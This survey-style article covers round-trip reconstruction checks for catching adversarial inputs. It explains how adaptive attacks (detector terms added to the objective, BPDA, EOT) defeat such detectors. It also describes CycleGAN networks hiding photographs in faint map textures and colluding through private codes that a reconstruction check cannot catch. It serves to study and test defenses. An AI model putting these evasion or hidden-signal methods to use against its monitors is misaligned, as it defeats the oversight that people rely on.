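# Round-trip generation checks for detecting manipulated and adversarial inputs

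## What a round-trip check is and how it is scored

A round-trip check is a test for manipulated inputs to a machine-learning model. It converts an input into another form (a caption, a translation, a compressed code), regenerates the input from that form alone, and flags the input if the original and the regenerated version differ too much. Researchers began using the idea against doctored images in 2017, and by 2026 they had extended it to speech, text and the internal states of language models.

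Suppose an attacker slightly changes the pixels in a photograph of a dog. A person still sees the same dog, but a captioning model, which describes images in words, now outputs "a red bus". Anyone who reads only the caption has no reason to doubt it. But an image generator given that caption produces a picture of a bus, which looks nothing like the photograph. This mismatch reveals the attack without anyone having to supply a correct caption or know how the pixels were altered, because the generated picture is compared with the photograph itself.

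In symbols, with x for the input, the check runs as follows:

- t = F(x)
- x′ = G(t)
- s = S(x, x′)
- flag x if s < τ

The forward model F, here the captioner, produces the intermediate t. The regenerator G, here the image generator, uses t to produce the regenerated input x′. The comparator S scores how alike x and x′ are, and τ is the threshold. Some checks measure distance instead of likeness and flag high scores, but the two approaches are essentially equivalent.

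A designer therefore has to choose a forward model, a regenerator, a comparator and a threshold. The forward model is often the model that needs protection, in which case the check directly tests the output that a user will read. The regenerator has to be accurate enough that clean inputs pass the check. The right comparator depends on how much the intermediate leaves out. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" doesn't specify the breed, pose or light, so the generator will draw a different dog, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would reject nearly every clean photograph. In such cases designers compare embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes so that similar content gets nearby vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way. The threshold sets how much mismatch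 to tolerate.

A useful intermediate keeps enough of an unmanipulated input to reconstruct it, and loses or visibly distorts what an attacker added. If the intermediate kept everything, x′ would equal x, so every input would pass and the check would detect nothing; if it kept almost nothing, every input would fail. It is not obvious in advance that any intermediate meets both requirements.

### Attackers and what they know

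Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine-learning system produce erroneous outputs. Most research limits the attacker to small changes. For a distance measure D and a perturbation δ, the attacked input x + δ must satisfy D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, and a common budget is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 256. Research uses this limit because a change that small should not alter the right answer, so a changed answer must be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect such a limit, but argue that a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

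A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular wrong output, and an untargeted attack any wrong output. The difference matters for a round-trip check because some errors are easier to detect than others. If an attack changes the caption of a dog photo from "dog" to "bus", the picture generated from the caption will clearly not match the original, but a picture generated from "wolf" may be similar enough to pass.

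Attackers also differ in their access to the model. White-box attackers have its parameters, while black-box attackers have no inside knowledge but can often send queries and read the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Denying attackers access gives only limited protection, because an adversarial input built against one model will often fool another.

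For a detector, though, it matters more whether the attacker knows the detector exists. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods against three kinds of adversary: one unaware of the detector, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but does not have the trained detector. One of the ten was a neural network that learned to separate clean images of handwritten digits from attacked ones, and it was 98% accurate against the unaware attacker. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and detector into a single function and searched for images that fooled both. They succeeded every time, and the average perturbation size rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

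An attack of this kind is adaptive. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defender has completely specified the defense, using knowledge of it and respecting only the agreed limits on the attacker. Against a round-trip check, an adaptive attacker who wants the caption t* must find a perturbation that meets two conditions within the budget:

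- F(x + δ) = t*
- S(x + δ, G(t*)) ≥ τ

To evade the check in the example, the photograph must still look like a dog to a person, yield the caption "a red bus", and score as similar to a generated picture of a bus. This is harder than fooling the captioner alone. But the comparator is usually a neural network too, and small perturbations can fool it for the same reasons they fool the captioner.

Designers can easily overestimate how much harder the second condition makes the attack, because an adaptive attack can fail simply because it was poorly designed. Another of the ten detectors ran a classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, and treated disagreement between the runs as a sign of attack. It caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then changed the objective so that each image had to fool many randomized copies of the network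 at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. A designer who had stopped at the first attempt would have reported a fairly strong defense. This seems to happen often. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

A good result against an attacker who is unaware of the check is weak evidence that the check is secure. Carlini and colleagues call it "an absolute bare-minimum". They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defender should assume the attacker knows the whole design. The principle still lets the defender keep a random choice secret, like a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. This exception can cover a check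 that randomly picks its regenerator or comparator for each input, though the attacker may still know the full list of options.

### Flagging an input or replacing it

Everything so far concerns detection, where the system flags a suspicious input and refuses it or passes it to a person. Regeneration can also be used for purification, where the system discards the original input and runs the protected model on the regenerated one, in the hope that regeneration has removed the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues write this as f(g(x)), where f is the classifier and g is a cleaning step with g(x) ≈ x. Purification always gives an answer and produces no flags for people to investigate, but every clean input also goes through the cleaning step and loses whatever detail that step removes.

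Purification also changes the attacker's task, because the error must now survive the cleaning. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to each pixel, and some cleaning steps yield no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the cleaning step as normal but leaving it out when they computed the gradient, which works because g(x) is close to x. PixelDefend, a purifier that uses a generative model of images, had a claimed accuracy of 46% under attack on small colour photographs, which their attack reduced to 9%.

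An adversarial input that regenerates to itself would defeat both uses, since there would be no mismatch to flag and cleaning would not remove the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found such inputs for Defense-GAN, another purifier, which replaces each image with the nearest one its generator can produce. They searched the generator's own outputs and found handwritten digits that were close to real ones but that the classifier misclassified. These needed a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an unprotected classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have left them unchanged. The actual system's search for the nearest image is imperfect and tended to shift them, which made this attack fail. A second attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

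### Counting the errors

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. Raising the similarity threshold an input must meet to pass increases both rates. An ROC curve plots one rate against the other over all thresholds, showing a trade-off that a single accuracy figure does not show. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy might be useless, or might be very useful if it never flags a clean input. They ask designers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

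The true positive rate is also flawed because it counts attacks that did not work. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out that an attack on a system with a detector succeeds only if it both changes the prediction and escapes detection. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) turns this into a measure called the undetected rate, which is the share of all attacks that fool the model and pass the check. Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs and 70 of them fool the captioner. The check flags 50 of those 70 and 10 of the other 30. The true positive rate is 60%, which suggests that 40 attacks got through, but only 20 of those fooled the captioner, so the undetected rate is 20%.

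A low undetected rate is informative only if the attack was strong, because a weak attack produces a low rate against any detector. The undetected rate also means little without the false positive rate, because a check that flagged every input would have an undetected rate of zero. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) therefore fixes the false positive rate and reports the share of targeted attacks that both fool the model and evade the detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, a common setting in the literature, a success rate of 94% could mean that 94% of the inputs fooled the model and the detector caught none of them, or that all of the inputs fooled the model and the detector caught 6%.

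Five percent sounds modest. Whether it is depends on how rare attacks are, which none of these rates takes into account. Take a check that catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%, and suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then divide like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

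Of the 50,085 flagged inputs, 90 are attacks, or about 1 in 556. Catching more attacks barely helps, since even if the check caught all 100, only about 1 in 501 flagged inputs would be an attack. For half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 clean inputs.

The arithmetic is Bayes' theorem, and security researchers met the problem long before they worked on neural networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation with a million log records and two break-ins a day. Even if a system caught every break-in, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. For *Dos and Don'ts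 of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) surveyed researchers who had written recent security papers, and 77% agreed that neglect of base rates is still frequent in the field. For rare attacks, Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision, the share of flags that are real, alongside the share of attacks caught.

The choice of threshold can suffer from the same neglect. One common rule picks the point on the ROC curve where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule for a detector that redraws images from their captions. The rule gives a percentage point of either rate the same weight, however rare attacks may be. Arp and colleagues warn of another mistake, tuning the threshold on the same data used to report results. A threshold chosen that way can perform quite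 differently on real traffic.

A defender also cannot treat the false positive rate as a fixed property of the detector, because an attacker can raise it deliberately. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes changes to a text that leave the classifier's answer correct but set off the detector. Under this attack, the false positive rates of three text detectors ranged from 40% to 80%, from 12% to 69% and from 19% to 52%, though the detectors made some of those errors without the attack. An attacker could do the same to a round-trip check by finding inputs that the forward model handles correctly but the regenerator rebuilds badly. If this produces enough false alarms, reviewers may stop checking them, as Axelsson feared.

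Two questions recur in work on round-trip checks. The first is whether an attacker who knows about the check can alter an input so that it fools the model and still passes. The second, which arises even without an attacker, is whether a good reconstruction shows that the intermediate is true. Suppose a captioner and an image generator are trained together and rewarded only when the generated picture matches the original. They could settle on "a red bus" as the caption for dogs. The generator would then draw a dog from that caption, and the false caption would score very well. Such a caption is a private code, a signal that the regenerator relies on even though its plain meaning is wrong. A check that only compares the original input with its reconstruction cannot distinguish a private code from an accurate description, which matters most when a person intends to read the intermediate and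 believe it.

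## Autoencoders that flag what they cannot rebuild, 2017–2018

The round-trip checks of 2017 relied on autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to copy their input. An encoder turns the image x into a code, a decoder turns the code back into an image ae(x), and training reduces the average difference between x and ae(x). In a round-trip check, the encoder is the forward model, the code is the intermediate and the decoder is the regenerator. If the code could store every pixel, the network could copy any image, so designers usually make the code smaller than the image, or add noise to the training images and train the network to return the clean originals. Both methods force the network to learn which patterns are typical of its training images.

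Using an autoencoder as a detector relies on the conjecture that real images occupy a thin region, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and that adversarial perturbations push images off it. For example, a handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images, has 784 pixels, but almost every way of filling them in looks like static. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should return a clean image almost unchanged but pull an attacked one back towards the manifold, leaving a large gap between the attacked image and its reconstruction. Such a detector would need no examples of attacks, so it would not depend on which attacks its designer knew. But because training shapes the network's behaviour only on clean images, it does not guarantee that the network will reconstruct attacked images poorly.

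### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, put detectors and a purifier in front of an image classifier that they left unchanged. The simplest detector measures the reconstruction error:

- E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

The detector flags the image if E(x) exceeds a threshold. The error can be the sum of the pixel changes (the L1 distance) or the Euclidean distance (L2), which gives more weight to large changes. Meng and Chen set the threshold using only clean images, so that each detector would wrongly flag at most 0.1% of digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, they allowed 0.5%.

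A small perturbation may leave only a small reconstruction error, which this detector would miss. Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier could still give very different answers for x and ae(x). Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a truck as a frog. Reconstruction may remove enough of the perturbation to bring back "truck", whereas a clean photograph should get the same answer both times. On CIFAR-10 they therefore added detectors that run the classifier on both images and compare P and Q, the probabilities it assigns to the possible classes before and after reconstruction. The comparator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

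- JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

Here KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over all classes of Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ), and the divergence is zero when P and Q agree. A very confident classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, which can hide differences between the two outputs. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw scores by a constant, 10 in one detector and 40 in another, before converting them to probabilities.

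If no detector flags the image, MagNet passes ae(x) to the classifier in place of x. Meng and Chen call this purification step the reformer and meant it for perturbations too small to detect.

They counted an attacked image as handled correctly if a detector flagged it or if the classifier labelled it correctly after the reformer had processed it. All the attacks in their main test targeted the classifier alone, not the detectors or reformer. The strongest attack they knew of was Carlini and Wagner's, which has versions that minimise the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance from the original image, or the largest change to any pixel.

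| Images | MNIST, bare classifier | MNIST, with MagNet | CIFAR-10, bare classifier | CIFAR-10, with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.1% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Attacked, few pixels changed | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Attacked, small Euclidean distance | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Attacked, small largest change | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |

The detectors and the reformer compensated for each other's weaknesses. An attacker can choose how confidently the classifier should be wrong, and higher confidence usually takes a larger perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the reformer handled most low-confidence attacks and the detectors caught most high-confidence ones. Accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence levels, where the perturbation was too large for the reformer to remove and too small for the detectors to flag reliably, but it stayed above 80%.

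These results depended partly on the attack used, even when the attacker knew nothing about MagNet. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines attacks that keep the total change across all pixels small, and *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against them.

Meng and Chen also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with full knowledge of the reformer, and it succeeded every time. They concluded that stopping such an attacker would be very difficult, so they tried to keep part of the defense secret. They trained eight autoencoders with an extra penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each test. An attack built against one autoencoder almost always succeeded against it, but the classifier remained over 90% accurate when the defender used any of the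 others. With a random pick, accuracy was about 81%. That is roughly seven eighths of 92.5%, as expected if the attack works only when the defender picks the autoencoder it was built for.

This test did not include an attacker who targets all eight autoencoders, though anyone who knew about them would have good reason to do so. It also left out the detectors, because the published attack could handle only one network. Meng and Chen acknowledged that their good results might only mean that the attacks of the time were too weak.

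### Adding the detector to the attack

To see how an attack can take a detector into account, start with the bare classifier. Let a = x + δ be the attacked image, t the class the attacker wants, and Zᵢ(a) the classifier's raw score for class i. Carlini and Wagner's algorithm starts from the clean image and adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise

- ‖a − x‖² + c · L(a), where L(a) = max(highest Zᵢ(a) among the other classes − Zₜ(a), −κ)

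The first term keeps the perturbation small. L(a) falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once the target's score is higher by the margin κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by trial and error.

A detector that flags scores D(a) above a threshold τ adds one more term:

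- d · max(D(a) − τ, 0)

This term is positive while the detector would flag the image, so the search pushes the score down. Once the image passes, the term is zero and only the rest of the objective guides the search. For a reconstruction-error detector, D(a) is ‖a − ae(a)‖. Since the autoencoder is a neural network, an attacker who has its parameters can calculate how each pixel affects that score.

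Carlini and Wagner used objectives of this kind in their study of ten detectors, and none of the ten withstood an attacker with full knowledge. One detector estimated how typical an image's internal features were of its assigned class. To beat it on MNIST, they first fooled the classifier and then adjusted the image until it passed the detector. The detector made the attack harder, raising the average perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against an attacker unaware of it, rating the attacked photograph as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

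That result counts against the idea that attacked images lie off the manifold, as does other evidence in the same study. Some of the detectors used principal component analysis, which describes each image by its weights on a fixed set of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images they capture. Attacked digits had unusually large weights on the last patterns, but Carlini and Wagner traced this apparent sign of manipulation to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always pure black until an attack leaves faint marks there. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10. None of the ten detectors was an autoencoder, but Carlini and Wagner also tested a closely related method, which reduces a digit to its leading weights and rebuilds it before classification. This round trip did not make the classifier harder to attack.

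In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet under Meng and Chen's condition that the attacker knows the design of the autoencoders but not their parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own as stand-ins for the defender's 16. For each image, they minimised the sum of the classifier and detector terms over all 32. They also set their detectors to flag 1% of clean images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's, so that an image that passed their stricter detectors would probably pass the defender's too.

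The attack on MagNet succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average perturbation rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The attacks were targeted, which is harder than the untargeted attacks Meng and Chen had used. Keeping the autoencoders' parameters secret gave very little protection, because images that fooled many autoencoders at once usually fooled unseen ones too.

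The same paper describes an attack on APE-GAN, a purifier that also tries to move images back to the manifold. The attack fooled both the classifier and APE-GAN, whose reconstructions were further from the clean originals than the attacked images were, at an average distance of 5.8 compared with 4.3. Reconstruction also made the faint lines that the attack had added more visible.

### Defense-GAN

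Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the encoder with a search. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic. To process an input x, Defense-GAN looks for the z that minimises

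- ‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the image G(z) to the classifier. In most of the experiments the search took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. Because the generator has seen only clean images in training, Samangouei and colleagues expected that it could not reproduce the perturbation.

The number of search steps controls how much of the input the reconstruction preserves. Under a simple attack on MNIST, accuracy was about 80% after 25 steps, 93% after 400 and 91% after 1,600. On clean digits, accuracy kept rising, from 93% to 99.6%. A long search rebuilds clean images better, but it also starts to rebuild the perturbation.

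The distance remaining at the end of the search can also serve as a detection score, where a large distance suggests an attack. Samangouei and colleagues tested this only against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Carlini and Wagner had already advised against relying on that attack because its inventors designed it to illustrate a property of neural networks, not to be strong. Even against this attack, the score detected small perturbations poorly at low false positive rates.

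As a purifier, Defense-GAN looked much stronger than MagNet. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack with full knowledge of the defense, four classifiers of digits kept accuracies of 92% to 99%, compared with 2% to 4% under MagNet. Samangouei and colleagues did not test Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10, but on small photographs of faces the classifiers kept accuracies of 75% to 82%. They credited the search, because an attacker has to trace a pixel's influence through all 200 steps to calculate how it affects the classifier's answer.

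Athalye and colleagues suspected that the defense seemed strong only because the gradient calculation was failing. Gradients traced through so many steps tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Samangouei and colleagues used an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, yet it succeeded less than 5% of the time against the best-protected classifier. With no limit, an attacker could replace the digit with a different one, so a success rate below 100% means that the attack failed to find perturbations that would have worked.

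Athalye and colleagues first tried to get around the problem by searching over z directly for misclassified digits. That attack failed because Defense-GAN's imperfect search shifted the digits.

### Attacking without a usable gradient

That method was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which they also used against PixelDefend. It applies to any step h that has no usable gradient. The attacker runs h as normal to get the classifier's answer, but works out the gradient as if h were a smooth function that behaves similarly. For a purifier, the simplest substitute is a function that leaves the image alone, which gives

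- ∇f(h(x)) ≈ ∇f(y), evaluated at y = h(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but over many steps it still leads to a misclassified image.

Other defenses need a different substitute. One converted each pixel's brightness into a row of zeros and ones, which jumps abruptly as the brightness changes. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with ramps when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack. They found that the attack must still use the real step to compute the classifier's answer, because using the substitute there too made attacks far less effective. BPDA was also the attack that succeeded against Defense-GAN only 45% of the time.

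Random defenses call for a different tool, Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), whose aim was to make objects and images that keep fooling a classifier when the viewpoint changes. If a defense applies a random transformation r to each input, a gradient from one run reflects only one draw. EOT attacks the average output instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

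- ∇ E[f(r(x))] = E[∇ f(r(x))]

At each step, the attacker therefore samples several transformations, averages their gradients and adjusts the image to match. Athalye and colleagues used this against a defense that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%. Carlini and Wagner had overcome MagNet's random choice of autoencoder in much the same way, by summing over 32 autoencoders. When a defense is random and also lacks a gradient, the attacker can average BPDA gradients. Neither tool was hard to use, and an open-source library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) included EOT as a ready-made component.

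### Detectors after the breaks

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them depended on gradients that attackers could not use directly, and the researchers completely broke all of those except Defense-GAN. After results like these, it was hard to argue that a detector was secure unless someone had tested it with an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner added that designers who rely on secret parameters should build a copy of the defense, attack the copy, and check whether the resulting inputs also fool the original.

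In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) used the protected classifier's own early layers as the encoder and trained a decoder to rebuild the image from their output. They reasoned that a perturbation that disrupts the classifier's features will also spoil the reconstruction. DAFAR detected every fast-gradient-sign attack on MNIST at a false positive rate of 0.16%. On CIFAR-10, it missed only some of the weakest attacks, at a false positive rate of 3.49%. But the experiments assumed attackers who did not know about the detector, and included no adaptive attack. This assumption is easy to miss because the paper calls such an attacker "gray-box", a term Meng and Chen had used for one who knows everything except the parameters. Liu, Yi and colleagues also recognised that a slight change in the features can sometimes change the classifier's answer while barely affecting the reconstruction. An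 adaptive attacker would look for such changes.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nowhere to Hide*, combined MagNet's two ideas in a detector called AEAE. It measures the reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's output, then flags unusual pairs of values. On CIFAR-10 it caught 94% of attacks on average, but it also flagged about 10% of clean images. In the paper's comparison of detectors, MagNet caught only 7% of attacks on average but flagged under 1% of clean images. That comparison did not count attacks that MagNet's reformer would have neutralised. The researchers also assumed in their tests that attackers were unaware of AEAE. An attacker who knew about it could add both of its scores to the attack's objective, much as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's detectors in 2017.

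## Training for cycle consistency: hidden signals and deflected attacks, 2017–2020

In 2017, the same year as MagNet, researchers began training networks to convert an input into something people look at, such as a map or a painting, rather than codes nobody has to read, and then back again. Their training objective, called cycle consistency, rewards a pair of networks when the second can recover the first one's input from its output. A round-trip check also compares the original with the reconstruction, but does so after training, to test an input.

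### The cycle-consistency loss

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) described CycleGAN, which translates images from one collection into the style of another, such as photographs into Monet paintings or horses into zebras. Many earlier systems learned from matched pairs of images, which are expensive to collect and don't exist for some tasks. CycleGAN needs only two unmatched collections, X and Y.

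It trains a network F that turns images from X into images like those in Y, and a network G that goes the other way. Two discriminators, which learn to tell real images from generated ones as in any GAN, push each output to look as if it belongs to the right collection. They do not tie an output to its own input. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network could pair photographs with paintings in any random order and still satisfy the discriminators. To narrow the choice they added the cycle-consistency loss:

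- L(F, G) = E‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁

E is the average over the training images, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. The first term grows as a photograph changes more when translated into a painting and back, and the second grows as a painting changes more when translated into a photograph and back. Training minimises the discriminators' losses plus ten times this loss.

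A translator may use the same idea to check a French sentence by putting it back into English. Zhu and colleagues also note that CycleGAN amounts to two autoencoders, each with a code that must pass for an image from the other collection. In round-trip terms, F is the forward model, F(x) is the intermediate and G is the regenerator. The hope was that if F(x) looks like a map and G can rebuild the photograph from it, F(x) must show the place in the photograph.

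### A photograph inside a map

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) takes its title from the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The researchers trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When they gave the trained networks a new photograph x, the photograph reconstructed from the generated map, G(F(x)), was nearly identical to x. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the match was closer than the map's visible content could explain. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed that area as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the same places in the reconstruction.

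Chu and colleagues looked for the missing detail by raising the contrast separately in each small neighbourhood of the map. Areas that had seemed plain turned out to contain a fine texture, over and above anything they saw in a real map after the same treatment. They then added random noise z to the generated map and measured how far the reconstruction moved:

- V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of three brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint for people to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. The visible part of a map consists of similarly smooth, broad shapes, so most of G's information about the photograph came from the texture and very little from the part that people can read.

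In another experiment, the researchers pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, in one place and then another, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced both trees. The changes to the map spread far beyond the trees' locations, but the tree still appeared when the researchers masked out the distant pixels. Adding the same change to the map of a different photograph did not reliably produce a tree, so the code seems to have depended partly on its surroundings.

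The training objective explains why such a code would develop. Many photographs, with different roof colours and trees in different places, correspond to the same map. A plain map doesn't contain the information G needs to reproduce the original photograph, but the loss penalises any difference from it. Two networks that pass this information through a channel the discriminator doesn't detect will therefore achieve a lower loss than two networks that produce plain maps. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this case as collusion in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases in which AI systems met an objective in unintended ways.

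Chu and colleagues saw a close connection with adversarial attacks. They took an arbitrary map y₀, chose an unrelated photograph x*, and searched from y₀ for a map y that minimised

- ‖G(y) − x*‖

An imperceptible change to virtually any map was enough to make G produce the chosen photograph. This is an adversarial attack on G. CycleGAN's training minimises ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, which has the same form as the attack's objective, so one can view F as a network that learns to attack G. Unlike the target of an ordinary attack, G also learns from this loss and becomes easier to attack, so the change needed to produce a chosen photograph got smaller as training went on.

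A small reconstruction error therefore shows that the intermediate image contains the information, but not that a reader would find it there. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels to hold the extra detail openly. Later researchers tried to destroy the hidden signal. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports flipping, rotating, shifting and recolouring the intermediate image during training, but the network still passed information through it. Adding random noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces lacked fine detail. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a filter inside CycleGAN that strips the finest texture from generated microscope images of cell nuclei. Software for outlining nuclei performed better as a result.

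A filter like this works only if the designer knows where the signal is. Text has no fine texture to remove, but choices of wording or punctuation could also carry a signal. This is a concern for the natural language autoencoders of 2026, in which one language model describes a network's activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from that description.

### Why reconstruction cannot fix the meaning

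A private code need not be faint. It can consist of perfectly legible labels with the wrong meanings, and then no filter will remove it. Let φ be any invertible relabelling of the intermediates, meaning that it gives each one a new label and never gives two the same label. Replace F with φ∘F, which applies F and then relabels the result. Replace G with G∘φ⁻¹, which undoes the relabelling before it regenerates the input. The new round trip is

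- G(φ⁻¹(φ(F(x)))) = G(F(x))

The reconstruction is the same for every input, and so is any score that compares it with the input.

Take a captioner with just two captions, "dog" and "bus", and let φ swap them:

| Photograph | Original caption | Picture drawn from it | Swapped caption | Picture drawn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | "dog" | A dog | "bus" | A dog |
| A bus | "bus" | A bus | "dog" | A bus |

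If the original pair has an average error of 0.1 on dogs and 0.2 on buses, so does the swapped pair. More photographs, longer training or a better comparator would not distinguish the pairs, because their errors are the same. Ten labels can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all with equal scores, and only one gives every label its ordinary meaning.

A discriminator trained on real captions helps only a little, because it can rule out only relabellings that change how often each caption appears. If 70% of the photographs show dogs and the rest show buses, a captioner that swaps the two labels will output "bus" 70% of the time, which the discriminator could detect. If the photographs are split evenly, the swapped captions have the same frequencies as the true ones, and the discriminator can't detect the swap.

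Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) proved in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* that zero loss does not determine a unique pair of CycleGAN networks. If a pair has a loss of exactly zero, including the discriminators' terms, then any rearrangement of one image collection that preserves all its probabilities yields another zero-loss pair. They also proved that any two zero-loss pairs differ by exactly one such rearrangement. Realistic image collections vary continuously, for example in lighting and size, so they allow infinitely many rearrangements. The cycle-consistency loss excludes pairings that cannot be undone, but a random pairing still satisfies it if the other network can reverse it.

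In theory, CycleGAN's training objective can have perfect solutions that are bad translations. Moriakov and colleagues tested whether training finds them by having CycleGAN translate MNIST digits into MNIST digits, where the obvious right answer was to leave every image unchanged. It learned to permute the digits instead, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

Moriakov and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to convert one kind of brain scan into another, and then mirrored its outputs left to right. The loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01, although the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the true scan, fell from 23.8 to 15.4. Adding a penalty for altering the image widened the gap, with a loss of 0.46 for the original outputs and 2.31 for the mirrored ones. But that penalty makes sense only if the input and the intermediate are the same kind of object. It can't be applied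 to a photograph and a caption, for example, because one can't be subtracted from the other. Moriakov and colleagues advised against using CycleGAN in critical tasks such as medical imaging when the two kinds of image differ substantially.

The relabelling argument requires both networks to change together. If a designer trains G separately on photographs with correct captions and then freezes it, a captioner that calls dogs buses will get back pictures of buses and fail the comparison. Training G independently therefore fixes the meaning of the intermediate, and the forward model cannot change it. Freezing G does not prevent faint signals, though. Chu and colleagues steered G to any photograph they liked without altering it.

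### Rebuilding an image from its predicted class

Correct labels can also fix what the intermediate means. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed a detector whose intermediate includes a class that the network has learned from labelled images, so training cannot swap the classes unnoticed. The detector uses a capsule network, a classifier with a small group of neurons, called a capsule, for each class. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length represents how strongly the network detects the class and whose direction describes the particular example, such as its pose. The network predicts the class with the longest vector, and a decoder redraws the image from that class's capsule.

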